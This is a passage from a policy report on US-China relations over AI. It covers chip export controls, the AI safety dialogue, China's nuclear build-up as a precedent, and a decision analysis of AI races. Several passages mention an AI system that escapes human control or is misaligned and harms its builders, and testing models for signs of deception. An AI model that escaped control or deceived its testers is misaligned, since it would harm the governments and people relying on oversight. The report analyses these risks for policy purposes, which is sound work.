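The incident channel needs a good deal of work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, the China analyst, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He thinks each government would have to take several steps:

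1. It would require large AI companies at home to report serious incidents.
2. It would agree with the other government on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. It would assign technical staff to handle the warnings, perhaps in an existing safety institute.

The first step would be a binding rule, the third level on the scale of seriousness about AI risk, so the channel could change domestic policy in both countries. Wang expects trouble at the second step, because Beijing wants equal terms and doesn't want Washington alone to define a serious threat to national security.

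By September 2026 the two governments had apparently learned to keep AI safety separate from chips. According to Wang, Greer had made clear that chip controls were not on the agenda, whereas in Geneva the Chinese had made them a main complaint. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks may have helped, because Chinese officials could raise their grievances about technology on another day of the same talks.

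But Beijing does not entirely separate AI talks from the wider relationship. On 28 September, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking about AI and described this as part of building a stable relationship with the United States. Beijing could therefore also suspend the talks if relations worsen.

### The two weeks after 16 November

The controls on rented chips tested this separation three days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen. The main events followed quickly:

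| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Washington announces the controls |
| 17 | China's foreign and commerce ministries object and threaten to respond |
| 19 | The controls take effect, and Xi meets Trump and calls for joint work on AI risk |
| 20 | Bessent announces an understanding on military AI |
| 24 | China extends its pause on the minerals ban |
| 25 | Washington announces plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China |
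| 30 | China announces export controls on some robots |

Beijing saw the rule as hostile. Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset China more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole, but under the unwritten bargain over minerals, Beijing could treat it as a new restriction and stop honouring its side.

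Beijing's threat to retaliate was conditional. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry asked for consultations in the same statement.

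Two days later Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that Beijing's official summary of the meeting left out the chip rule. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing wanted to emphasise the overall direction of relations.

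Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how far. In one interview, Bessent said both that the principle covered "any military decisions" and that it covered only major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the meeting. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how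 anyone would check compliance.

A strict version of the rule would slow the Chinese military down, because waiting for a person takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. If Beijing accepted such a limit and let others verify it, that would be a costly signal. So far the rule is only a statement, and only one side has reported it.

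On 24 November, China extended the pause on its minerals ban by two months, three days before the pause was due to end. It could have punished Washington by letting the pause end. By early December it had announced no measure that it publicly tied to the chip rule.

The robot controls come closest to a countermeasure. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for some legged and wheeled robots and for certain joints and software. The commerce ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and said it had notified other governments in advance, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats the controls as a reply to July's American restrictions on foreign robots. China's controls include detailed limits on weight, speed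 and the ability to jump or climb, which officials probably did not draft in two weeks.

China may impose more restrictions. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor website, cites a Reuters report that China will restrict some AI and biotechnology products.

### Three ways to read November

In November, Beijing was angry, but it kept exporting the minerals and asked for more cooperation on AI. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the spiral model, in which a hostile American move makes Beijing angrier and less willing to cooperate on anything. At least three explanations are possible.

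One explanation is that Chinese leaders separate the two subjects. On this view, they resent losing access to chips, but they also worry about AI systems that nobody controls and see no reason to give up protection against them because of the chip dispute. China's attendance in September, less than two weeks after the distillation accusations, supports this explanation.

Another explanation is that Xi postponed his response. He was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and wanted it to go well, and he expected to see Trump again in Miami in December. The new pause on the minerals ban lasts only until 27 January 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until about mid-February to get licences under the new American rule. Beijing could therefore wait to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule while keeping the minerals ban,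 its strongest leverage, in reserve. Wong expected Beijing to choose limited measures over ending the truce.

American firmness may partly explain why China backed down from its threat after Washington tightened its controls, but Washington was also being friendly. Trump praised Xi warmly in Shenzhen. On 23 November, hours before China extended the pause, he helped Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia after a scandal had forced him out. Beijing was responding to both pressure and reassurance, so its restraint can't be credited to pressure alone.

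Postponement is probably the main explanation, because it accounts for why the extension was so short. It doesn't explain why Xi raised AI risk at all, when he could have kept to trade and Taiwan. The coming months should help distinguish these explanations. If Beijing brings back the minerals ban but continues the AI dialogue, it is treating them separately. If it suspends the dialogue as well, American pressure on chips will have damaged work on safety, as the feedback claim predicts. If it extends the pause again while Washington enforces the rule strictly, the hawks will have a stronger case.

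The dialogue is an early test of how Beijing responds to American moves. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November, eleven days after the chip rule. It isn't clear whether that session took place. But Chinese and American officials held their first talks on farm trade in Beijing a week after the rule, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* (2026), so at least some lower-level contact continued.

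The G20 summit in Miami had also settled nothing by early December, since it was scheduled for 14 and 15 December (Gândul, *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and presenting it as a setting for the two leaders to meet. According to the German article, they are expected to discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan.

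### Few cases and many causes

Five American moves are too few to test either model properly, and they overlapped with tariffs, tensions over Taiwan, the war with Iran and the Nvidia scandal. China had also been pursuing self-reliance for decades, so more of it after an American move was to be expected.

Both leaders were also bargaining. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that a farm deal would help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections. Xi gained from looking like a reliable partner in front of the region, so he may have had more reason than usual that week to respond mildly to the chip rule.

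American officials also choose when to act. If they announced the rule just before the summit partly because they judged that Xi would not cancel the meeting, we can learn little from the case about how Beijing reacts to pressure it was not already inclined to tolerate.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and neither wants to help the other. On this view, the two countries can talk more warmly about accidents while competing harder over chips for years. He still thinks the talks can help both governments understand the risks.

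### Safety practice in Chinese companies

Beijing's actions on minerals and summits are good evidence of how threatened it feels, but poor evidence of whether Chinese developers take fewer precautions as a result. The feedback claim depends on developers doing so.

The clearest changes in Chinese developers' safety practice are promises and official requirements, such as the 2024 safety pledge and the content tests for chatbots. Neither shows whether a company now tests its most advanced models more thoroughly for dangerous abilities or signs of deception.

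American controls could be affecting testing in China by leaving companies short of chips. A company with too few chips may well cut its tests first, since customers will notice a weaker model sooner than a missing test. But companies with plenty of chips are also under pressure to release models quickly, so thin testing in China would not by itself show that the controls caused it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same company's tests before and after it lost access to chips, or compare companies that lost a lot of computing power with others that lost little.

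The controls on rented chips may allow such a comparison. Companies that relied on data centres in Singapore or Malaysia should lose more than companies with their own chips in China. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chip-makers have already suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. If the companies that lose the most publish fewer safety results with their next models, or test those models for less time before release, that would be the first direct evidence that American pressure makes Chinese AI less safe.

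Beijing could also require better tests whatever Washington does. The robot controls show that it will impose costs on a leading Chinese industry when it sees good enough reason. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, and shares in one of the best known, Unitree, fell by as much as 9.2 per cent after the announcement. A government that can require export licences for robots could also order companies to delay an AI model, though a delay would be a much greater burden.

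Outsiders may learn more if the dialogue continues. In a speech reported by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Officials from each country could then ask which dangers the other's developers test for, and whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.

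## The nuclear precedent: China's build-up and American missile defence

The chip controls are only four years old, so they can't show how Beijing responds to American pressure over a long period. Missile defence offers a longer record. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited such defences. China's nuclear arsenal, then one of the smallest among the recognised nuclear powers, has since become the fastest-growing. Scholars disagree about how far the American withdrawal caused this build-up. As in the dispute about AI, some think China reacted to the United States and others think it would have built up anyway.

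### How interceptors make an arsenal too small

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A country with that policy can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its warheads would survive the attack, get past the enemy's defences and do unacceptable damage. Specialists call this assured retaliation. The enemy's counterforce weapons, which target nuclear forces, might destroy most of the country's missiles before launch, and interceptors might stop the rest. Effective missile defences therefore lower the odds of successful retaliation, as the American think tank Defense Priorities (2022) explains.

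An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers combine. Suppose Beijing thinks that ten warheads landing on American cities would be enough to deter Washington. If the American defence can stop *D* warheads, and a share *s* of China's force survives a first strike, China needs a total of

*N* = (10 + *D*) / *s*

warheads. Suppose also that the defence has 40 interceptors and must fire four to be sure of stopping one warhead. It can then stop ten. If engineers improve the interceptors so that two are enough, the same 40 can stop twenty.

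| American defence | Warheads it stops | China needs, if one in five survives | China needs, if half survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 interceptors, four per warhead | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 better interceptors, two per warhead | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| 200 better interceptors, two per warhead | 100 | 550 | 220 |

If only one in five of China's warheads would survive a US first strike, China must build five more for each warhead the United States can intercept. A Chinese planner could therefore conclude that 40 interceptors had doubled or tripled the force he needed, even if American officials sincerely considered them a modest precaution.

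China could also respond without building more warheads. Mobile missiles and submarines are harder to destroy, and in the last row of the table, raising the share of warheads that survive from a fifth to a half reduces the number China needs by 330. China could instead launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. It would then need only 110 warheads against the largest defence in the table, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Decoys and attacks on satellites are among the ways to beat a missile shield for less than the shield costs, according to Benjamin Giltner of the Cato Institute (quoted in Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). Even if China feared only interceptors, it would have had some choice about how many warheads to build.

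### From the treaty to the silos

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002, mainly to prepare for attacks by states such as North Korea. The system that followed became active in 2004 and now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm it.

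China improved its missiles but did not rush to build warheads. Hui Zhang, a specialist on its nuclear programme, once estimated the whole arsenal at about 170 warheads and saw no convincing evidence that it had grown significantly. In the mid-2000s China deployed its first road-mobile, solid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) mentions scholars who already thought a major increase in the arsenal might be coming, but it describes a government that still wanted only to be able to retaliate. In 2014 China put several warheads on one type of missile, something it had known how to do since the early 1980s.

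China had about 290 warheads in 2019, fewer than half of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland, according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*. In 2021 several private research groups, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, found three large fields of missile silos in satellite images of the Chinese desert. Korda (2026), a member of that team, writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the fields can hold up to 320 missiles.

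| | Pentagon | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | about 290 |
| 2020 | low 200s | |
| End of 2024 | low 600s | about 600 |
| January 2026 | | about 620 |
| 2030 (projection) | more than 1,000 | |

The two columns start from different figures, so the arsenal roughly triples in the Pentagon's estimates and a little more than doubles in the independent ones. There is also less independent confirmation than there seems to be, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on the estimates published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *World nuclear forces*, published in SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that perhaps 34 of China's warheads are deployed and that the rest are in storage.

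The growth has recently slowed. The Pentagon's latest report says China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than before, and SIPRI's estimates imply that it added only about 20 in 2025. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to pass 1,000 by 2030. Some of these could go to the new silo fields. The table of forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 150 warheads for the missiles there, about half of what China will eventually need. One warhead in every silo would bring the total to a little under 800, so passing 1,000 would require more new missiles or several warheads on some missiles.

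No treaty limits China's nuclear build-up or American missile defence. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026, and El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, the White House said Trump would press Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin for reductions, but a senior official expected no deal. The 2024 statement that people must control the use of nuclear weapons didn't restrict their number.

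### Golden Dome

American missile defence may soon become much larger. On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered a national shield, since named Golden Dome, meant to stop missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The older system was officially only for rogue states, but "peer" and "near-peer" plainly include Russia and China.

What the Pentagon is actually building is less clear. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it was giving priority to attacks by rogue states and to surprise strikes on American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he plans two stages:

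- By 2028 the Pentagon would connect and improve existing systems.
- By 2035 it would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

Twelve companies are also competing to design interceptors based in space, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years and still could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein replies that the office's estimate is for a different system from the one he is building, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the office's analysts on the design. Congress may not pay for all of it, since the Senate majority leader has indicated that the $18 billion Trump wants for the next stage is unlikely to be approved.

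A Chinese planner has even less information than the Congressional Budget Office. He could plan for the modest system that Guetlein describes or for the full shield in Trump's order. A new silo field takes years to build, so he has to guess at American defences a decade ahead. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. If so, Golden Dome could add to the Chinese arsenal even if Congress cancels most of it.

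### Three accounts of the build-up

Kakihara (2026), in a paper for a Harvard programme, sorts existing explanations of China's nuclear build-up into four groups: assured retaliation, a nuclear shield for conventional operations, great-power politics, and the security dilemma. Assured retaliation and the security dilemma overlap a good deal, because a state that wants only to be able to retaliate will need more warheads when its rival's defences improve.

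*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) is the most detailed study of Chinese thinking from before the build-up. Cunningham and Fravel read Chinese military textbooks and more than sixty articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science, and interviewed military and civilian experts. They concluded that China would keep its policy of assured retaliation and expand its forces only modestly, even though the United States was clearly seeking superiority. They also thought China would leave some doubt about whether its promise of no first use would still hold after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

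The forecast of modest expansion was wrong. The forecast about policy has been more accurate, since Beijing still promises no first use and says it keeps its forces to the minimum it needs. But China is developing satellites and radars that would allow launch on warning, which Cunningham and Fravel classed as a departure from assured retaliation.

Fravel returned to the subject after the silos were discovered. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) again used Chinese-language sources but gave more weight to the danger of a limited nuclear war. As China's conventional forces grew stronger, Chinese experts worried more that the United States would use a small nuclear weapon to avoid losing a war in the region. American work on lower-yield weapons added to that fear. On this account, China's conventional build-up helped create the nuclear threat it was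 responding to.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he separates technical reasons for the build-up, such as the need to get past interceptors, from political ones, and examines how China's top leaders make decisions. He thinks they came to see a large arsenal as a source of political strength that would make the United States accept China's rise, although they had no precise idea how. His evidence includes the leadership's declared aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system", a much grander phrase than the "lean and effective" force in China's 2006 defence white paper.

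A government that thinks Washington will never tolerate its rise might want more warheads out of fear, ambition or both, so a political motive isn't necessarily an expansionist one. Zhao's account fits Glaser's mixed type, a state that is both expansionist and insecure, at least as well as it fits a China that only wants to dominate.

*Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (2023), by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, argues that several motives together drive the build-up. It sets out rival models of China's motives and compares the forces each would predict with the forces China has. Hans Kristensen likewise told The Diplomat (2025) that the build-up may reflect both Xi's goal of a "world-class military" and concern that American defences could stop a Chinese counter-attack.

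American hawks prefer to explain the build-up by China's ambitions. Zhang reports that some officials and analysts believe China wants parity with the United States, the means to coerce its neighbours, or a force for fighting a limited nuclear war. A monograph from the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) considers whether China sizes its force to match a threat, but describes the threat as one that Chinese strategists "claim to fear".

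### Does the timing fit?

China began to build the silos around 2020. If American defences had caused the build-up directly, it should have started soon after 2002. Chinese experts had complained about those defences all along, so alarm among experts was not enough to start the build-up.

In an earlier article for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Zhao attributed the delay to the priorities of China's top leaders. For decades they saw no immediate foreign threat and thought other things, presumably including economic growth, mattered more than warheads. Their view of their situation then changed, at a time of worsening disputes with the West.

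Zhang has a different explanation, based on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars seldom use. He thinks China has always sized its nuclear force to deal with its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building missiles and making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. They had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but this apparently didn't worry them, because they regarded it as nearly an ally. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and the old force was no longer adequate.

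Zhang finds that Beijing settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. That timing rules out several popular explanations for the build-up. Golden Dome came about a decade too late to explain the silos, and Trump's first term and the chip controls also came after the decision. Washington announced its best-known low-yield weapon, a warhead for submarine missiles, only in 2018, so it may help explain China's interest in smaller warheads but not the original scale of the build-up.

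Zhang's and Zhao's explanations are much harder to tell apart by timing. Xi took power in 2012, around the time that Zhang says the United States became China's main adversary. Either a more ambitious leader or a more threatening rival could therefore explain a mid-decade decision. The two causes may also be connected, since Xi might have been quicker than another leader to see America as an enemy. How much the United States was responsible for the growing rivalry is also debatable. In 2011 the Obama administration announced a "pivot" of diplomatic and military attention to Asia, but it did so largely in response to China's growth and its disputes with its neighbours.

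### Does the scale fit?

Current American missile defence is too small to explain the build-up by itself. If each of the 44 interceptors stopped one warhead, and a fifth of China's force survived a first strike, China would need 220 extra warheads to offset the interceptors. It has added about 330 since 2019 and seems to want several hundred more. If some interceptors missed, it would need fewer than 220.

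Fear of American counterforce weapons would close the gap. If only a tenth of China's force survived an American strike, China would need 440 extra warheads to offset those 44 perfect interceptors. A Chinese planner who also expected the defence to grow could justify well over 1,000. Zhang thinks the survival of China's forces was the main worry and treats counterforce weapons and missile defence as one problem, which seems right because each greatly magnifies the other's effect.

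The same reasoning also makes the security-dilemma explanation hard to disprove. A government that fears what its rival might build in fifteen years can justify almost any number of warheads. Zhao's account doesn't predict a number either, because nobody knows how many warheads would make Washington respect China.

The scale of China's build-up counts against the hawkish claim that China is close to nuclear parity. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400. Even with 1,000, China would have little more than a quarter of the American total, and Zhang considers parity impossible. But a hawk who worries about how fast China could expand its arsenal later has reason to count launchers instead. SIPRI estimates that China already has more ICBM launchers than either country, and it could have at least as many ICBMs as either by about 2030.

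China's choice of weapons also suggests mixed motives. Silos, mobile missiles and early-warning satellites all make it harder for an attacker to disarm China. But the *Bulletin*'s table also assigns about 100 warheads to the DF-26, a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres that can't reach the American mainland. According to Korda, the Pentagon thinks the DF-26 would be well suited to a low-yield warhead. China might want such weapons to deter a limited American strike, as Hiim and colleagues' argument implies, or to frighten Washington away from helping Taiwan.

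The security dilemma probably explains why China's leaders found the old force inadequate. Zhao's account better explains why they expanded it when they did and why they were willing to build so much. If so, American defences and counterforce weapons were necessary for the build-up but not sufficient, and a more relaxed Chinese leadership might have tolerated them for longer.

### Each side leaves itself out

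Trump's order says that Golden Dome will guarantee America's "secure second-strike capability". A successful shield would take that same capability from China. Representative Joe Wilson, who supports the programme, told Semafor that the shield would deter China by making it "unfeasible to attack the United States". That is reassuring if China plans to attack first, but a Chinese leader who wants only to be able to retaliate would take it to mean that the United States could attack China without being hit back.

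The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* lists China's 460 ICBMs and 300 silos among the reasons to build the shield. It treats China's military growth as clearly meant to limit American power and threaten Taiwan, and doesn't consider whether China built some of the silos in response to earlier American defences. This is the last step in the feedback claim, in which Americans take China's response as proof of what they already believed.

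Washington also refused to acknowledge that it and China were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, the one assurance that might have mattered. Talmadge (2019) points out that even the Obama administration avoided describing the relationship as one of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can escape unacceptable damage. The United States instead looked for ways to limit the damage China could do in a war. From an American point of view this was prudent, since no president wants to tell voters that he has accepted their vulnerability.

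Beijing is just as poor at seeing how its actions look to others. In its November 2025 white paper, China says that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", even though its nuclear build-up is the fastest in the world. The Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel studied mostly doubted that the Americans would mistake the ambiguity in China's no-first-use promise for preparation to strike first. Cunningham and Fravel warned that this ambiguity might increase American suspicion, encourage planning for attacks on China's nuclear forces, and so cause the arms race that China had hoped to avoid.

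China has also done little to reassure the Americans since. Korda reports that the Pentagon sees no Chinese interest in broader arms control, or even in an agreement to notify each other of missile launches. Zhao finds that Chinese officials want a stable political relationship first. But that condition is hard to meet because an unexplained build-up makes the relationship less stable.

Supporters of American pressure can argue that American restraint achieved nothing. For two decades the United States kept at most 44 interceptors, far too few to stop a serious Chinese attack, and China expanded its nuclear arsenal anyway. The argument has some force, but the restraint applied only to interceptors. Over the same period the United States improved its counterforce weapons and declined to say that it accepted China's ability to retaliate, so Beijing never saw the kind of restraint that would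 have tested the spiral model properly.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record suggests that it will be very hard to find a single motive for China's AI programme. Twenty years of missile tests, satellite images and Chinese military writing have not settled whether China built its silos out of fear or ambition. China also wants AI for economic growth, a motive it doesn't have for building warheads.

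Thirteen years passed between the end of the treaty and the start of the reforms in which Xi decided on a larger force. In 2012 an American could reasonably have said that missile defence had done no harm. China's mild response to the chip controls so far is equally poor evidence that they will do no harm, because a leader with different priorities can act on an old grievance. AI develops much faster than missile forces, so the delay may be shorter this time. If it is long, though, it will be harder to blame the United States for what China does, because so much else will have changed.

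The failed forecast of 2015 is a reason for caution about sources on Chinese attitudes to AI risk. Cunningham and Fravel carefully studied what Chinese experts thought, but they could not interview planners or operators from China's missile force. The decision belonged to a few leaders, who may have been making it as the article went to press. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese attitudes to AI risk also comes from experts, advisers and technical committees. These sources may describe their own views accurately and still be a poor guide to Xi's.

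Official language was also a poor guide to China's nuclear build-up. Beijing kept promising no first use and a minimum force while its arsenal more than doubled. It could keep the same wording because "minimum" means whatever the leaders think they need. "AI under human control" is about as flexible, so Chinese leaders could keep repeating it even if they greatly changed how fast they build AI or how carefully they test it.

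### Where the comparison breaks down

Outside observers can count warheads, at least roughly. Private researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite images, and their estimate is now very close to the Pentagon's. However, the Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, and Korda's team has not found enough evidence in its images to confirm this. AI is far harder to observe. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what the model inside can do, how well its developers tested it, or whether they delayed it because a test went badly. Each government will therefore rely more on its assumptions about the other and take longer to discover when they are wrong.

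A nuclear deterrent can also be large enough. China's reached that point against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and China stopped expanding it. It did not need to match further Soviet increases as long as enough of its own warheads would survive an attack. It isn't clear that AI has such a point. If a slightly weaker system can protect a country from a stronger one, China could feel safe in second place. But if the leader's advantage keeps growing, no fixed level of ability would be enough. In that case, mutual restraint would be harder to achieve than it was with nuclear weapons.

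The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an AI system may be misaligned. Nuclear forces can endanger their owners through accidents and false alarms, and Korda mentions reports of silo lids that didn't work properly. But warheads have no aims of their own, so a frightened government can build more of them and reasonably expect to be safer, at least until its rival reacts. If a government responds to fear by rushing an AI system it can't control, the system may harm that government before anyone else.

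This gives Beijing a reason for caution about AI that it never had about warheads, and the reason doesn't depend on trusting the United States. The nuclear case therefore can't show that American pressure would make China careless about misalignment. It does show that a Chinese government can face American pressure for years, keep its public statements much the same, and then expand its arsenal on a scale that most people who studied it did not expect.

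## Decision analysis: the two mistakes when AI may threaten both sides

Scholars still disagree about why China built its missile silos, and Washington will have to choose an AI policy before it knows whether China seeks security or expansion. It therefore risks making one of two mistakes. It may press a security-seeking China and start a spiral, or it may trust an expansionist China and invite further demands. Decision analysis compares these mistakes by how likely each is and how much harm it would do.

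### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that China is expansionist. (The trust formula used *p* for the opposite, the chance that a rival is trustworthy.) Washington can choose pressure, which means withholding chips and racing ahead on AI, or restraint, which means easing off both in the hope that China will do the same. Suppose that pressure on a security-seeking China does the United States *S* = 10 units of harm, and restraint toward an expansionist China does *E* = 40. A policy that suits China's type does no harm. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

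Pressure has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*, and restraint has an expected cost of *pE*. Pressure is the better choice when *pE* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which rearranges to

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *E*) = 10/50 = 0.2.

An American who puts the chance that China wants more than security at 0.3 should favour pressure, even though she thinks it probably doesn't. Hawks' policy can make sense without their believing the worst of China, as long as they believe that misplaced trust would do much more harm than needless pressure.

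The danger of misalignment changes this result. Suppose pressure speeds up the race, leaves less time for safety work and so adds an expected loss of *R* = 30. An expected loss is a probability multiplied by the damage, so *R* could stand for an extra 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 300. The United States bears this loss whatever type China is. Pressure now pays only if

*p* > (*S* + *R*) / (*S* + *E*) = 40/50 = 0.8.

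But restraint could also make misalignment more likely. If China is expansionist and careless, and American restraint lets it take the lead, the first very capable system might come from developers with poor safeguards. Suppose this adds *Q* = 30 to the cost of misplaced trust. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*S* + *R*) / (*S* + *E* + *Q*) = 40/80 = 0.5.

*Q* depends on how seriously China takes AI risk, as well as on its type. An expansionist China that feared losing control of AI would add little or no *Q*, and the threshold would go back towards 0.8. If China were careless whatever its type, restraint would add *Q* in both cases and cancel out *R*.

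| What the example counts | Pressure pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| The two mistakes alone | 0.2 |
| Also misalignment from a faster race | 0.8 |
| Also a careless expansionist China taking the lead | 0.5 |
| The same, but with China careless whatever its type | 0.2 |

Two Americans could agree that *p* is 0.4 and still disagree about policy, because one worries about American haste and the other about Chinese carelessness.

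### If China's type responds to the policy

The analysis so far assumes that American policy can't change *p*. Under the feedback claim, it can. Suppose *p* is 0.55. The expected loss is 0.45 × 10 + 30 = 34.5 from pressure and 0.55 × 70 = 38.5 from restraint, so pressure is slightly better. Now suppose that restraint would lower *p* to 0.45, perhaps because Chinese officials with wider aims would lose influence. The expected loss from restraint would then be 0.45 × 70 = 31.5, and restraint would be the better choice.

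Restraint is the better choice in this example if it brings *p* below about 0.49, a fall of only six percentage points. But the fall has to come from a change in China itself. If restraint only made Americans more hopeful about China, their estimate of *p* would fall and they would be no safer.

The deterrence model predicts a change in the other direction. If concessions encouraged ambitious officials in Beijing and raised *p* to 0.65, the expected loss from restraint would be 45.5. Hawks can also argue that steady pressure lowers *p* because Chinese leaders learn from it that expansion doesn't benefit them. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and in the nuclear case China took more than a decade to respond.

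### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the lasting harm from a rival that is deterred but still hostile. In the example, pressuring an expansionist China brings no loss beyond *R*. If pressure made China more hostile and raised *p* from 0.55 to 0.65, the example would count that as an improvement, because pressure would be less likely to be needless and its expected loss would fall from 34.5 to 33.5.

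In reality, the United States would suffer losses even from an enemy it deterred. It would have to pay for larger forces, live through crises that might go wrong, and manage without Chinese help when an AI system escaped. Let *H* be the total loss, which the United States bears under either policy if China is expansionist. *H* affects the choice only if policy changes *p*, because otherwise it adds the same expected loss to both policies. If *H* is 20 and restraint lowers *p* to 0.45, the advantage of restraint grows from 3 to 5. If instead pressure raises *p* to 0.65 and restraint leaves it at 0.55, pressure is still the better policy unless *H* is above 50.

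The example also treats all forms of pressure alike. A crash programme to build superintelligence would surely speed up the race, but chip controls might slow it down if they held China back more than they spurred it on. *R* would then be smaller for the controls than for the crash programme. This difference matters because, with *p* at 0.55 under pressure and 0.45 under restraint, pressure becomes the better policy as soon as *R* falls below 27.

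Real governments can also mix the two policies, or try one for a year and then change course. Changing course helps little if the first mistake is irreversible, as it would be if people lost control of a very capable system.

### Models of AI races

Several researchers have modelled a race in which the winner's AI may harm everyone. They disagree about whether a shared danger makes the competitors more careful.

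Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
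4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
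| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In this model, less enmity always means less risk, which supports the case against needless pressure. Information about rivals' capabilities increases the risk because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety. Seeing the rival's move made cooperation easier in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, but teams in this model see only how capable their rivals are, not what they choose.

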